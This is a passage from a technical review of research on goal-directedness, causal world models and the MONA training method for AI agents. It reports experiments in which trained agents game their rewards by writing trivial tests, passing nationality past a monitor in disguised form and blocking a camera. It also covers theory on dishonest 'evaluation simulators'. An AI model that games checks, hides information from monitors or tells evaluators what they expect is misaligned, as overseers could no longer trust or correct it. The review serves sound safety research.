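A mouse searching for cheese cannot do better than one wandering about if there is no cheese in the grid, or if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is 0 in both cases if the utility is the same whatever the mouse does. This seems less damaging than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest, because MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of evidence, and neither case provides any.

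Their point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the food from another mouse. Its behaviour in one grid fits all of these goals, but those goals lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A score for a stated goal can still help compare two systems in the same setting, but it does not establish which goal either system has.

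Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measures treat everyone except the agent as part of a fixed environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, one moving away from it could be bluffing. Causal games can represent this, but the calculations quickly become too large. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations and looking for features such as persistence without first specifying a goal.

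They doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter, since different internal mechanisms can pursue the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because researchers usually study the activity inside one language model as it runs rather than compare the raw weights of many.

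### Combining behaviour with internal evidence

In February 2026, Arghal, Chen and colleagues published *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, later presented at ICML. They examined how GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, moved through mazes towards a goal square when given the whole maze as text. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

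The model always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

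That conclusion needs some caution because the real map predicted the model's behaviour better than the reconstructed one. The model's moves were optimal about 87% of the time on the real map and 82.5% on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to forcing the probe to choose a single position each for the agent and the goal. Reconstructed maps that allowed several candidate positions did better than the real one, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

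A probe can also find information that the model does not use. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that store information about a goal from those that only appear to have one. Arghal and colleagues tried a preliminary intervention, replacing the model's internal activity with activity from a maze with the agent or goal in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once. They saw no effect when they changed a single layer at the points used to decode the map, so it is unclear whether the model was using that map to choose its moves.

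## MONA, a training method justified by incentive analysis, 2025

Developers cannot yet reliably determine a language model's goals, but they choose what its training rewards. In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and six colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method to stop agents from learning long plans that earn a high reward but do something unwanted, even when nobody can detect the problem. Farquhar had earlier tested path-specific objectives only in simulations, but the experiments in *MONA* included language models.

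### One-step and multi-step hacks

A one-step reward hack is a single bad action that scores well, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that earn a high reward only in combination. For example, an agent that writes the tests for its own code can write very easy tests and then write code that would fail harder ones.

Farquhar's team consider multi-step hacks more dangerous because early actions can undermine the evaluation of later ones, or lead to situations no human has seen before. They compare this with a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Because the rules of Go define winning exactly, a strategy that wins is good even if it baffles people. When the reward is imperfect, a high score for a baffling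 strategy might only mean that it exploits a mistake in the reward.

### What the agent maximises

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱr_T,

where each r is a reward, T is the last step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward at the end therefore reinforces the early actions that made it possible. MONA maximises only

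rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ.

Here rᵢᴵ is the immediate reward and rᵢᴬ is the approval of an overseer, a person or model that estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted (myopic), so it takes an action's later effects into account only through the overseer's approval.

Suppose an agent receives 0.6 for writing easy tests and then 1 for its code, or 0.8 for writing thorough tests and then 0.7 for its code. With γ = 1, ordinary training favours easy tests because their total reward is 1.6 rather than 1.5, whereas MONA favours thorough tests because it compares only the first-step rewards and trains the coding step separately. Developers can do this with a neural network by splitting each recorded episode into single steps, adding the approval to each reward and running their usual algorithm.

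The agent can still carry out long plans, because each action can earn approval for contributing to one. If the approval equals the reward that an expert could expect to earn from that point on, an optimal MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. At every step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, which is a standard way to improve a policy.

If the approval instead comes from the best possible policy, MONA also finds a best possible policy. This is reassuring only if the reward is right, because the policy that maximises a faulty reward may be a hack. An overseer who perfectly predicted that policy's rewards would then teach the agent to hack. MONA therefore depends on an overseer who judges whether a plan seems good as well as how well it will score.

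### The incentive theorem

*MONA* compares two causal influence diagrams. In both, the action aᵢ affects the state that follows it, sᵢ, which affects the next state, and so on. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward is a utility node, so there are paths of the form

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ.

In the MONA diagram, the only utility nodes for aᵢ are the immediate reward and the approval, and both depend on sᵢ. Later states have no path to either.

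Theorem 3.1 states that a MONA agent choosing aᵢ has an instrumental control incentive on sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, but on no later state or reward. An ordinary agent has one on every state and reward from step i onwards. The proof applies the graphical criterion from *Agent Incentives*. That criterion can rule an incentive out but cannot establish one, so the proof shows that the MONA agent has no such incentives on later states and rewards, but only that an ordinary agent can have them.

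The paper informally explains the incentive as the gain from controlling a variable directly, but this describes the value of control instead. The conclusion still holds because later states have no value of control either. The recommender that Everitt and colleagues redesigned in 2021 to pursue predicted clicks is a special case of MONA that uses no reward from the environment. Unlike a path-specific objective, MONA does not require estimating how a delicate part of the world would have developed without the agent.

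The theorem leaves several routes to bad behaviour open.

- The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by misleading a human rater about the action it is taking now.
- A series of actions that each seem best to the overseer might add up to a hack by accident.
- A trained system may have goals other than its reward and make long plans to pursue them. Richard Ngo had raised a similar objection to myopic training in 2020.

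The theorem also requires that the diagram have no arrow from later states to the overseer's approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens before giving approval, the diagram needs that arrow, and the agent can gain by influencing those states, just as in ordinary training.

### Three experiments

In the main experiments, ordinary training and MONA used the same feedback. They differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions.

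| | Writing tests and code | Judging loan applications | Grid with a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash | A policy calculated from a table of states |
| Length | 2 steps | 2 steps | Up to 50 steps |
| Runs of each method | 10 | 5 | 10 in a version with neural networks |
| Ordinary training | Trivial tests and wrong code | Near-perfect score by using nationality | Blocks the camera and scores twice |
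| MONA | Better code on held-out tests | About 70% correct, without using nationality | Scores once, as intended |

In the coding task, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to solve it. Another language model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had found a shortcut. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent also tried such tricks during training but did not learn them. It earned less training reward but did better on unseen tests.

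The set-up was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at these problems, so Farquhar's team left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer.

In the loan task, the agent summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were almost perfect. Its score fell sharply when the team changed only the nationality in each application, which showed that its summaries conveyed nationality in a form the monitor missed. The same change made no difference to the MONA agent.

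The monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. The team once reversed the penalty by mistake, so that the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, and it still concealed the information. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that concealment can arise without pressure from a monitor, and the contrast with MONA still holds.

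The third task used a four-by-four grid. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each of two boxes it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the team added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without blocking the camera over a range of horizons.

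In the neural network version, MONA also worked on an agent that always hacked at the start of training, and the agent stopped hacking. MONA can therefore remove hacking an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

A longer horizon does not always make an agent more dangerous, or even increase its reward. The paper gives a three-step problem in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and one looking two steps ahead earns −91, because the better short-term choice happens to lead to the better ending.

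The team also built an auction game, expecting ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried several ways of coordinating but ended up bidding competitively, as they did under MONA, so the game could not show a benefit from MONA. The three successful tasks are good evidence that MONA removes the reinforcement for a multi-step hack, but they are less informative about long, realistic tasks because the team designed them to make hacks easy to find and observe.

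### Approval that depends on outcomes

One way to automate approval is to have a frozen model finish the task and use its reward as the approval. Farquhar's team tried this with the loans, having a frozen model make a decision from each summary. Nationality soon affected the decisions again. Although the agent could no longer gain by coordinating with its later self, it could gain by writing summaries that influenced the frozen model.

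*MONA* lists six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves actions that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. The main language model experiments used approval of this kind.
3. The overseer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market. Traders might foresee that a hack will score well without mentioning that it is a hack.
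4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and bases approval on the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Some feedback from the world may be harmless. In the comments on the team's *MONA* blog post, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. This fits the theorem, which already allows an incentive on the next state.

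### Costs and conditions of use

MONA does not prevent one-step hacks. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test, until the penalty for long programs removed the benefit. Developers therefore have to choose steps that are small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to cause unacceptable damage. This could severely restrict a highly capable agent.

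MONA can also make an agent less capable. The agent misses brilliant strategies that the overseer does not understand, as well as harmful ones, so it would struggle to find a move like AlphaGo's. The team considers this a reasonable tradeoff for strongly superhuman systems, but wrote that MONA is probably unnecessary for current ones and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

The MONA paper predicts that monitoring will become less reliable as agents improve. Suppose an agent learns to make money by sending out malicious software, and a scanner catches it. Ordinary training against the scanner might teach the agent to disguise the software. MONA would not, because the disguise would not make the action seem more useful to the overseer.

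That advice dates from January 2025, when Shah saw little serious reward hacking in practice. In July, Steven Byrnes (2025) wrote in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had often lied and cheated. This strengthens the case for testing MONA on current systems, although MONA would not stop cheating that takes only one step.

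### Replication and criticism

The core team moved on to other projects without testing whether MONA could compete with ordinary training on tasks they had not designed to be hackable. They had tried more realistic settings at first, but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models.

A reader of the *MONA* post asked whether the overseer could choose the actions itself. The team replied that the agents' true performance had risen during training, so the agents had learned something a frozen copy would not have known. In the coding task, however, the team had told the agent to program badly and had not handicapped the model that judged its tests. The paper does not include a stronger comparison in which the overseer chooses the actions.

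*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the grid with the camera. It reports that the agent hacked 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and 0% under MONA, but these figures come from data Google DeepMind had released, not from new training runs. Heath's contribution was to replace the perfect approval with approval from simple trained classifiers. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

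Heath warns that an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack. The new runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. The classifiers also learned to recognise hacks from examples, while MONA is meant for cases where the overseer cannot recognise them. It is still unknown how well MONA works with approval that a developer could realistically provide.

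Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he doubts that it can produce sufficiently capable AI. He also worries that a system trained only on short-term feedback might develop long-term desires anyway. When Shah argued that training encourages power-seeking only if it brings benefits within the period that the rewards cover, Byrnes replied that people plan far beyond any feedback they have received, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who had a 30-year career plan. Byrnes presents this only as a possible problem with MONA.

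Byrnes also points out that standard training from human feedback already resembles MONA, and he thinks this resemblance limits long-term power-seeking. Training on checkable tasks is still short-sighted to some extent, but he expects developers may give up that short-sightedness to make their systems more capable.

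## What an agent's behaviour reveals about its knowledge and goals, 2024 to 2026

Incentive analysis uses a causal diagram to predict what a trained agent will do. From 2024, members of the working group and others also reasoned in the opposite direction, starting with an agent that performs well and asking what it must know about its environment, how it would behave in conditions nobody has observed, and whether training can make it report what it knows.

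### Why robust agents need causal knowledge

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can cope with a large enough range of changes to that environment. In their conference talk, they gave the example of a medical assistant trained on records of symptoms, painkiller use and confirmed diseases. The people in the records take painkillers when they feel ill, so painkiller use is evidence of disease. The assistant is then used to assess a patient who always takes painkillers because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. If it has learned only the correlation, it may treat the painkillers as a sign of a new illness.

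The theorem concerns an agent with one decision. Someone changes the environment through a "local" intervention σ, which alters a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it or adding noise. They can also pick at random among several such interventions. The agent knows what kind of change to expect but cannot practise in the changed environment. It responds with a policy π_σ, which has to satisfy the regret bound

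E[U under π_σ] ≥ E[U under the best policy for σ] − δ

for every such σ. If δ is 0, these policies together determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility, including variables that the agent never observes. If δ is small but positive, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected.

The result also needs three assumptions.

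- The decision affects the utility directly and not by changing the environment. This holds for a diagnosis but not for a robot's movements.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves. If one treatment were best for everybody, a doctor could prescribe it without knowing anything about the causes of disease.
- The probabilities are not finely tuned. For example, a variable might change how much the utility varies but not its average, in which case the agent's choices would not reveal it.

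An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the idea by working backwards from the utility. To keep utility high despite disturbances, the agent must know how the direct causes of utility affect it, how other variables affect those causes, and so on.

The proof recovers these relationships from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose low air pressure makes rain more likely, and an agent scores 1 for correctly predicting whether it will rain. The chance of rain when the pressure is low is 0.8, and an investigator who can see the predictions but not the weather wants to work out that number.

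1. The investigator tells the agent that, with probability q, something will force the pressure low. Otherwise, something will force the day to be dry. The chance of rain is then 0.8q.
2. The investigator raises q from 0. An optimal agent switches its prediction from "dry" to "rain" when 0.8q = 0.5, which happens at q = 0.625.
3. Dividing 0.5 by 0.625 gives 0.8.

Suppose a similar experiment with high pressure gives 0.1. The two answers differ, so the pressure affects the rain. If the variable were a barometer reading instead, forcing it up or down would not change the chance of rain, so the two answers would be the same. The investigator can also find the chance of rain when nothing interferes with the pressure. If this is 0.45, the pressure must be low half the time.

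An imperfect agent's behaviour gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.1, the agent could switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so the investigator would put the chance of rain between 0.73 and 0.89. The investigator must also know the utility function and which variables exist. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 simulated environments, each with two binary hidden variables.

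The theorem limits what training can achieve from data alone. Records of a disease and its symptoms are usually not enough to determine which causes the other without further assumptions. If a training method could guarantee good predictions after any change to either, its predictions would reveal the direction of causation. So no method can guarantee this from those records alone.

Richens and Everitt say that a robust agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that its policies contain the same information as such a model. The agent need not store this information in a recognisable form or use it to plan.

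### Agents with many goals

The first theorem excludes agents that change their surroundings. Ceriscioli and Mohan (NeurIPS 2025) extended it to some of these agents in *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the extension as partial in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can pursue many goals in one environment, instead of one goal in many changed environments. They define a world model as the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that the agent can see the whole state, there are finitely many states, the probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.

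A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving any goal of depth up to n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

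|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When the true probability of a transition is 0.3, the estimate derived from an optimal agent's behaviour is off by at most 0.15 at goal depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. For an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate, the error at depth 201 is still at most 0.07. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge of transitions to pursue long goals, even if it often fails.

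To extract the probabilities, an investigator makes the agent bet. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 30% of the time. The investigator gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left first, then try the closed door n times and have it open at most k times;
- turn right first, then try the closed door n times and have it open more than k times.

The investigator looks only at the first turn and repeats the question with larger values of k. An optimal robot turns right when k is small, and left once "at most k" becomes the more likely outcome. With 10 tries, the robot switches at k = 3, and the estimate (k − ½)/n is 0.25. With 100 tries, it switches at k = 30, and the estimate is 0.295. Each try counts as two steps and the first turn as one, so these goals have depths of 21 and 201.

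An agent that cares only about the next step may not need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can bound the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's policy. For example, if all the agent's actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so its choices would give no information about them.

They tested a simplified version of the extraction procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 with the least training data to 0.034 with the most. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error with the most data only to 0.031. After 10,000 steps, the agent had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, which would leave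 its own estimate of a 20% probability off by about 0.03. The recovered probabilities therefore seem to have been about as accurate as the agent's own estimates.

The procedure worked even though the agent failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. This is good evidence that an outsider can extract a world model from an agent's behaviour. But Richens and colleagues had built the agent to learn transition probabilities and plan with them, so the experiment does not test whether an agent not designed to learn a world model would acquire one.

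An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue many goals than to cope with many changes in its environment. Suppose a robot can press a switch that changes both whether a lamp is on and whether the room is bright. To achieve any goal involving the lamp and the light, the robot needs to know only how likely each combination is after it presses the switch. It does not need to know whether the lamp lights the room or the bright room turns on the lamp. The direction of causation matters if somebody else opens the curtains, because a robot that believed a bright room turns on the lamp would expect the lamp to come on.

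### Agents that are good only on average

Both theorems require good performance across a family of changes or goals, although the proof for general agents uses only a small set of bets. Real systems do well on many tasks but fail badly at others. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the worst-case requirement with an average one and allowed agents to choose at random.

Suppose an agent has to bet on one of two outcomes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If it picks the worse bet 10% of the time, it succeeds 74% of the time instead of 80%, a relative loss of 7.5%. In general, this loss is

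w × 4m/(1 + 2m),

where w is how often the agent picks the worse bet and m is how far the better bet's chance is above ½. An agent with a low average loss must therefore usually be right when the odds are clear. Nayebi uses this to put a limit on the average error in the transition probabilities that an investigator could recover from the agent's bets.

In a large environment, this guarantee is weaker than it looks. If a state has 1,000 possible next states, their probabilities add up to 1, so guessing 0 for each gives an average error of only 0.001. Nayebi's limit on the error is always larger than the agent's average loss, so it improves on that uninformed guess only if the average loss is below 0.1%.

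Nayebi also considers agents that see only part of the state, a case that Richens and colleagues left open. Different hidden processes can produce identical observations, so the agent's choices may not reveal the true transition probabilities. But if two histories require clearly different predictions and the tasks test those predictions, the agent must distinguish the histories in its memory to achieve a low average loss, though it need not remember differences that no task tests.

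Nayebi also shows that even perfect transition probabilities do not determine counterfactuals. This weakens a suggestion by Richens and Everitt that models recovered from capable agents could support the formal definitions of harm and similar concepts. For example, a causal model that predicts only survival rates cannot distinguish the two treatments in *Counterfactual harm*, only one of which killed patients.

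Richens and Everitt cite some more direct evidence from a trained network, a language model that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its predictions changed accordingly when the researchers altered it. This supports the general idea that good prediction leads to a world model. The theorems do not yet give useful numbers for a large language model, because nobody can list the states of the world it deals with or measure its losses on all the necessary bets.

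### Predicting choices in new conditions

Even an agent that understands its environment can be hard to predict. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it. Under these assumptions, different internal models can still fit the same observations and lead to different choices in other environments.

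In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the observed population, 40% of patients have normal blood pressure. Among these patients, A always works and B works half the time. The AI will now treat people who also take a drug that gives everyone normal blood pressure. Nobody has observed how the other 60% would respond to either treatment after the drug changed their blood pressure.

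A could therefore work for 40% to 100% of all patients, and B for 20% to 80%. The AI might believe that A is better by up to 80 percentage points or worse by up to 40, so an observer cannot predict its choice. If 90% of patients had normal blood pressure to begin with, A would work for at least 90% and B for at most 55%, so the AI would be certain to choose A.

When the change fixes a variable at z and the agent has no other relevant information, an observer can rule out decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

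P_d(success and z) > P_d*(success and z) + 1 − P_d*(z).

The left side is the worst that d could do after the change, and the right side is the best that d* could do. If no decision d meets this condition, some internal model that fits the observations would make d* optimal.

Bellot and colleagues derived similar results for other kinds of prediction.

- **Several environments:** seeing the agent perform well in more environments can narrow the range of possible choices.
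- **Unspecified changes:** if the observer knows that a variable will behave differently but not how, past behaviour rules out nothing. Data from the new environment can help.
- **Fairness:** past behaviour cannot show whether the agent believes its decisions are counterfactually fair. If the average outcome for a group is 0.7, the agent might believe that belonging to another group would change it by anything from −0.7 to +0.3.
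- **Harm:** past behaviour can limit how much harm the agent believes it is causing.

The paper's printed formula for harm seems to be wrong. It gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5 for the two treatments in *Counterfactual harm*, although one of them harms nobody. The correct range is 0 to 0.2.

The predictions become weaker if the agent has a slightly wrong model, does not always choose the best option, or pursues something other than the recorded utility. Suppose the medical AI has its own idea of a successful treatment, and the observer knows only that this idea agrees with at least 90% of recorded successes. The AI might then believe that A is worse than B by up to 64 percentage points, instead of 40. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea of success relates to the recorded one, the AI's behaviour provides no limit. In a poster on the paper, Bellot and colleagues suggest improving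 the predictions by using knowledge of the agent's decision-making process, such as a causal diagram.

### When the wrong goal passes every test

The case in which an agent pursues something other than its training objective is the subject of Friedl and colleagues' 2026 paper. They say that an agent's goal misgeneralises if it meets two conditions:

1. in every training condition, its policy is optimal for the training objective U;
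2. in some new conditions, its policy is optimal for a different objective Ũ, but very poor for U.

The second condition separates a wrong goal from a lack of ability. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is an example of a wrong goal, which it could learn because reaching the end of the level and getting the coin required the same actions in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that if two objectives have the same optimal policies throughout training, a training method that might produce any optimal agent might produce one that pursues the wrong objective.

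They apply this to eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described and named in 2021. The task is to train a capable system to report what it believes, including about "latent" variables that its developers cannot observe. For example, a weather system might have to say whether the sun was shining, given measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. If the developers have only those measurements, they cannot check the answer directly.

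- An answer is **truthful** if it is correct.
- An answer is **honest** if it is the one that the system considers most likely, given what it observes.
- An **evaluation simulator** gives the answer that the evaluator would consider correct.

If the weather system assigns a 70% probability to the sun having been shining, "sunny" is the honest answer even if the day was cloudy. Unlike the working group's earlier definition of deception, this definition of honesty does not refer to intention, but it requires the system and its developers to describe the world with the same variables.

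Friedl and colleagues use the theorem about robust agents to prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the right answer. Developers might then hope to train for honesty by rewarding correct answers. The paper's two main theorems cover the case where the evaluator can make mistakes.

Under Theorem 5.1, if agents can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes during training, every agent that is optimal in training is dishonest and acts as an evaluation simulator. Suppose an engineer checks an agent's assessments of computer code and treats any program that passes its tests as correct. When the agent sees a bug that the tests miss, it gets more reward by calling the program correct. If the engineer instead pressed the wrong button at random 5% of the time, the agent could not predict the mistakes, and honest answers would still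 get the most reward.

Theorem 5.2 applies even if the evaluator never makes a mistake in training. Suppose the engineer labels every training program correctly but would miss subtle bugs in harder programs. During training, an agent that reports whether code is correct gives the same answers as one that predicts the engineer's verdict. They disagree only about the harder programs. If the training strategy is "indifferent" between agents that are optimal in training, it may produce the agent that predicts the verdict.

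In this theorem, a training strategy consists of an objective based on what the developers can observe, a way of choosing training data, and a learning algorithm. A strategy is indifferent if, as far as the developers know, it could produce any agent that is optimal in training. Adding more questions does not help if the evaluator still makes mistakes in some conditions outside the training data.

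The theorem leaves several possibilities open. Developers might use feedback from a model's internal activity, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. They might also improve the evaluator until it makes no mistakes in any condition the system could meet. Or the learning algorithm might favour honest agents over evaluation simulators, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn, and this could happen even in training that uses only behaviour. Friedl and colleagues state in their abstract that no such training can be certain to produce an honest agent, but the theorem supports this only if the training is also indifferent.

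The theorems give limited information about real models, which are rarely optimal even in training. A model might fail to learn an evaluator's mistakes and so remain honest about some of them. Theorem 5.2 shows that perfect training scores cannot guarantee honesty, but not how likely a model is to be dishonest. Estimating that would take experiments in which the researchers know the answer and the evaluator does not. Friedl and colleagues propose building models with hidden knowledge for this purpose, and studying how well honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones.

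## Who did the work and where it was published, 2019 to 2026

The programme began at DeepMind, but university researchers, most of them doctoral students, led more than half of the papers the working group lists. Everitt co-authored nearly all of them.

### How the group formed

Everitt wrote the first diagram papers in 2019 with colleagues at DeepMind. They included Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, who co-wrote two of that year's papers and two more by 2021.

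The link with Oxford began in 2019 when, as Carey recalls in his thesis, he and Everitt talked about whether Pearl's causal models could help with problems in AI safety. They met at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Carey, who had trained as a doctor before he turned to AI, led the institute's AI safety team from 2019. According to his CV, he presented *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* at a DeepMind seminar and a DeepMind workshop in Iceland that year. When the paper came out in 2020, he shared first authorship with Eric Langlois, who was affiliated with DeepMind, the University of Toronto and Toronto's Vector Institute.

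The collaboration was therefore at least a year old when the working group formally began. The Future of Humanity Institute dated the founding to late 2020, while Carey's CV gives 2021. In its announcement, the institute said the other members came from Oxford and Toronto, and credited the new group with four papers. One was the reward tampering paper, which DeepMind researchers had first released in August 2019.

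People often joined after commenting on drafts. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues thanked Carey, Langlois, James Fox and Silvia Chiappa, all of whom later became co-authors. In its 2021 progress post, the group thanked Carolyn Ashurst, Sebastian Farquhar and Zachary Kenton, who each led a paper released in 2022. Membership remained informal, and the group invites anyone working on a related topic, via its website, to ask about joining its meetings.

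In their July 2023 tutorial, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt showed a slide listing 13 members. Five were at Oxford, two at Imperial College London and two at Google DeepMind. King's College London, University College London, New York University and the University of Barcelona had one each, and nobody was listed from Toronto.

### The papers

The group's website, Causal Incentives, listed 20 papers in April 2025. Everitt was an author of all but two, *Counterfactual Harm* and *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*. The list did not yet include *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which had appeared at NeurIPS in 2024. The table adds that paper and four from 2025 led by Google DeepMind researchers.

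| Year | Paper | First author and affiliation at the time | Other DeepMind authors | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Understanding Agent Incentives* | Everitt, DeepMind | Ortega, Barnes, Legg | None listed |
| 2019 | *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* | Everitt, DeepMind | Kumar, Krakovna, Legg | IJCAI workshop |
| 2020 | *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* | Carey, Oxford (joint with Langlois) | Langlois, Everitt, Legg | AAAI workshop |
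| 2021 | *Agent Incentives* | Everitt, DeepMind (joint with Carey and Langlois) | Langlois, Ortega, Legg | AAAI |
| 2021 | *How RL Agents Behave* | Langlois, DeepMind and Toronto | Everitt | AAAI |
| 2021 | *Equilibrium Refinements* | Hammond, Oxford | Everitt | AAMAS |
| 2021 | *Reward Tampering* | Everitt, DeepMind and Australian National University | Hutter, Kumar, Krakovna | *Synthese* |
| 2021 | *PyCID* | Fox, Oxford | Everitt, Langlois | SciPy |
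| 2022 | *Why Fair Labels* | Ashurst, Alan Turing Institute and Oxford | Chiappa, Everitt | AAAI |
| 2022 | *Path-Specific Objectives* | Farquhar, Oxford | Everitt | AAAI |
| 2022 | *A Complete Criterion* | van Merwijk (joint with Carey, Oxford) | Everitt | AAAI |
| 2022 | *Counterfactual Harm* | Richens, at DeepMind by August 2022 | None | NeurIPS |
| 2023 | *Discovering Agents* | Kenton, DeepMind | Kumar, Richens, Everitt | *Artificial Intelligence* |
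| 2023 | *Reasoning about Causality in Games* | Hammond, Oxford | Everitt | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| 2023 | *Human Control* | Carey, Oxford | Everitt | UAI |
| 2023 | *On Imperfect Recall* | Fox, Oxford | None | TARK |
| 2023 | *Honesty Is the Best Policy* | Ward, Imperial | Everitt | NeurIPS |
| 2023 | *Characterising Decision Theories* | MacDermott, Imperial | Everitt | Released online |
| 2024 | *The Reasons that Agents Act* | Ward, Imperial | Everitt | AAMAS |
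| 2024 | *Robust Agents* | Richens, Google DeepMind | Everitt | ICLR |
| 2024 | *Measuring Goal-Directedness* | MacDermott, Imperial | Everitt | NeurIPS |
| 2025 | *MONA* | Farquhar, Google DeepMind | Six colleagues | Released online |
| 2025 | *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* | Everitt, Google DeepMind | Richens, Bellot, Shah | Released online |
| 2025 | *General Agents* | Richens, Google DeepMind | Abel, Everitt | ICML |
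| 2025 | *The Limits of Predicting Agents* | Bellot, Google DeepMind | Richens, Everitt | ICML |

### Who led which part

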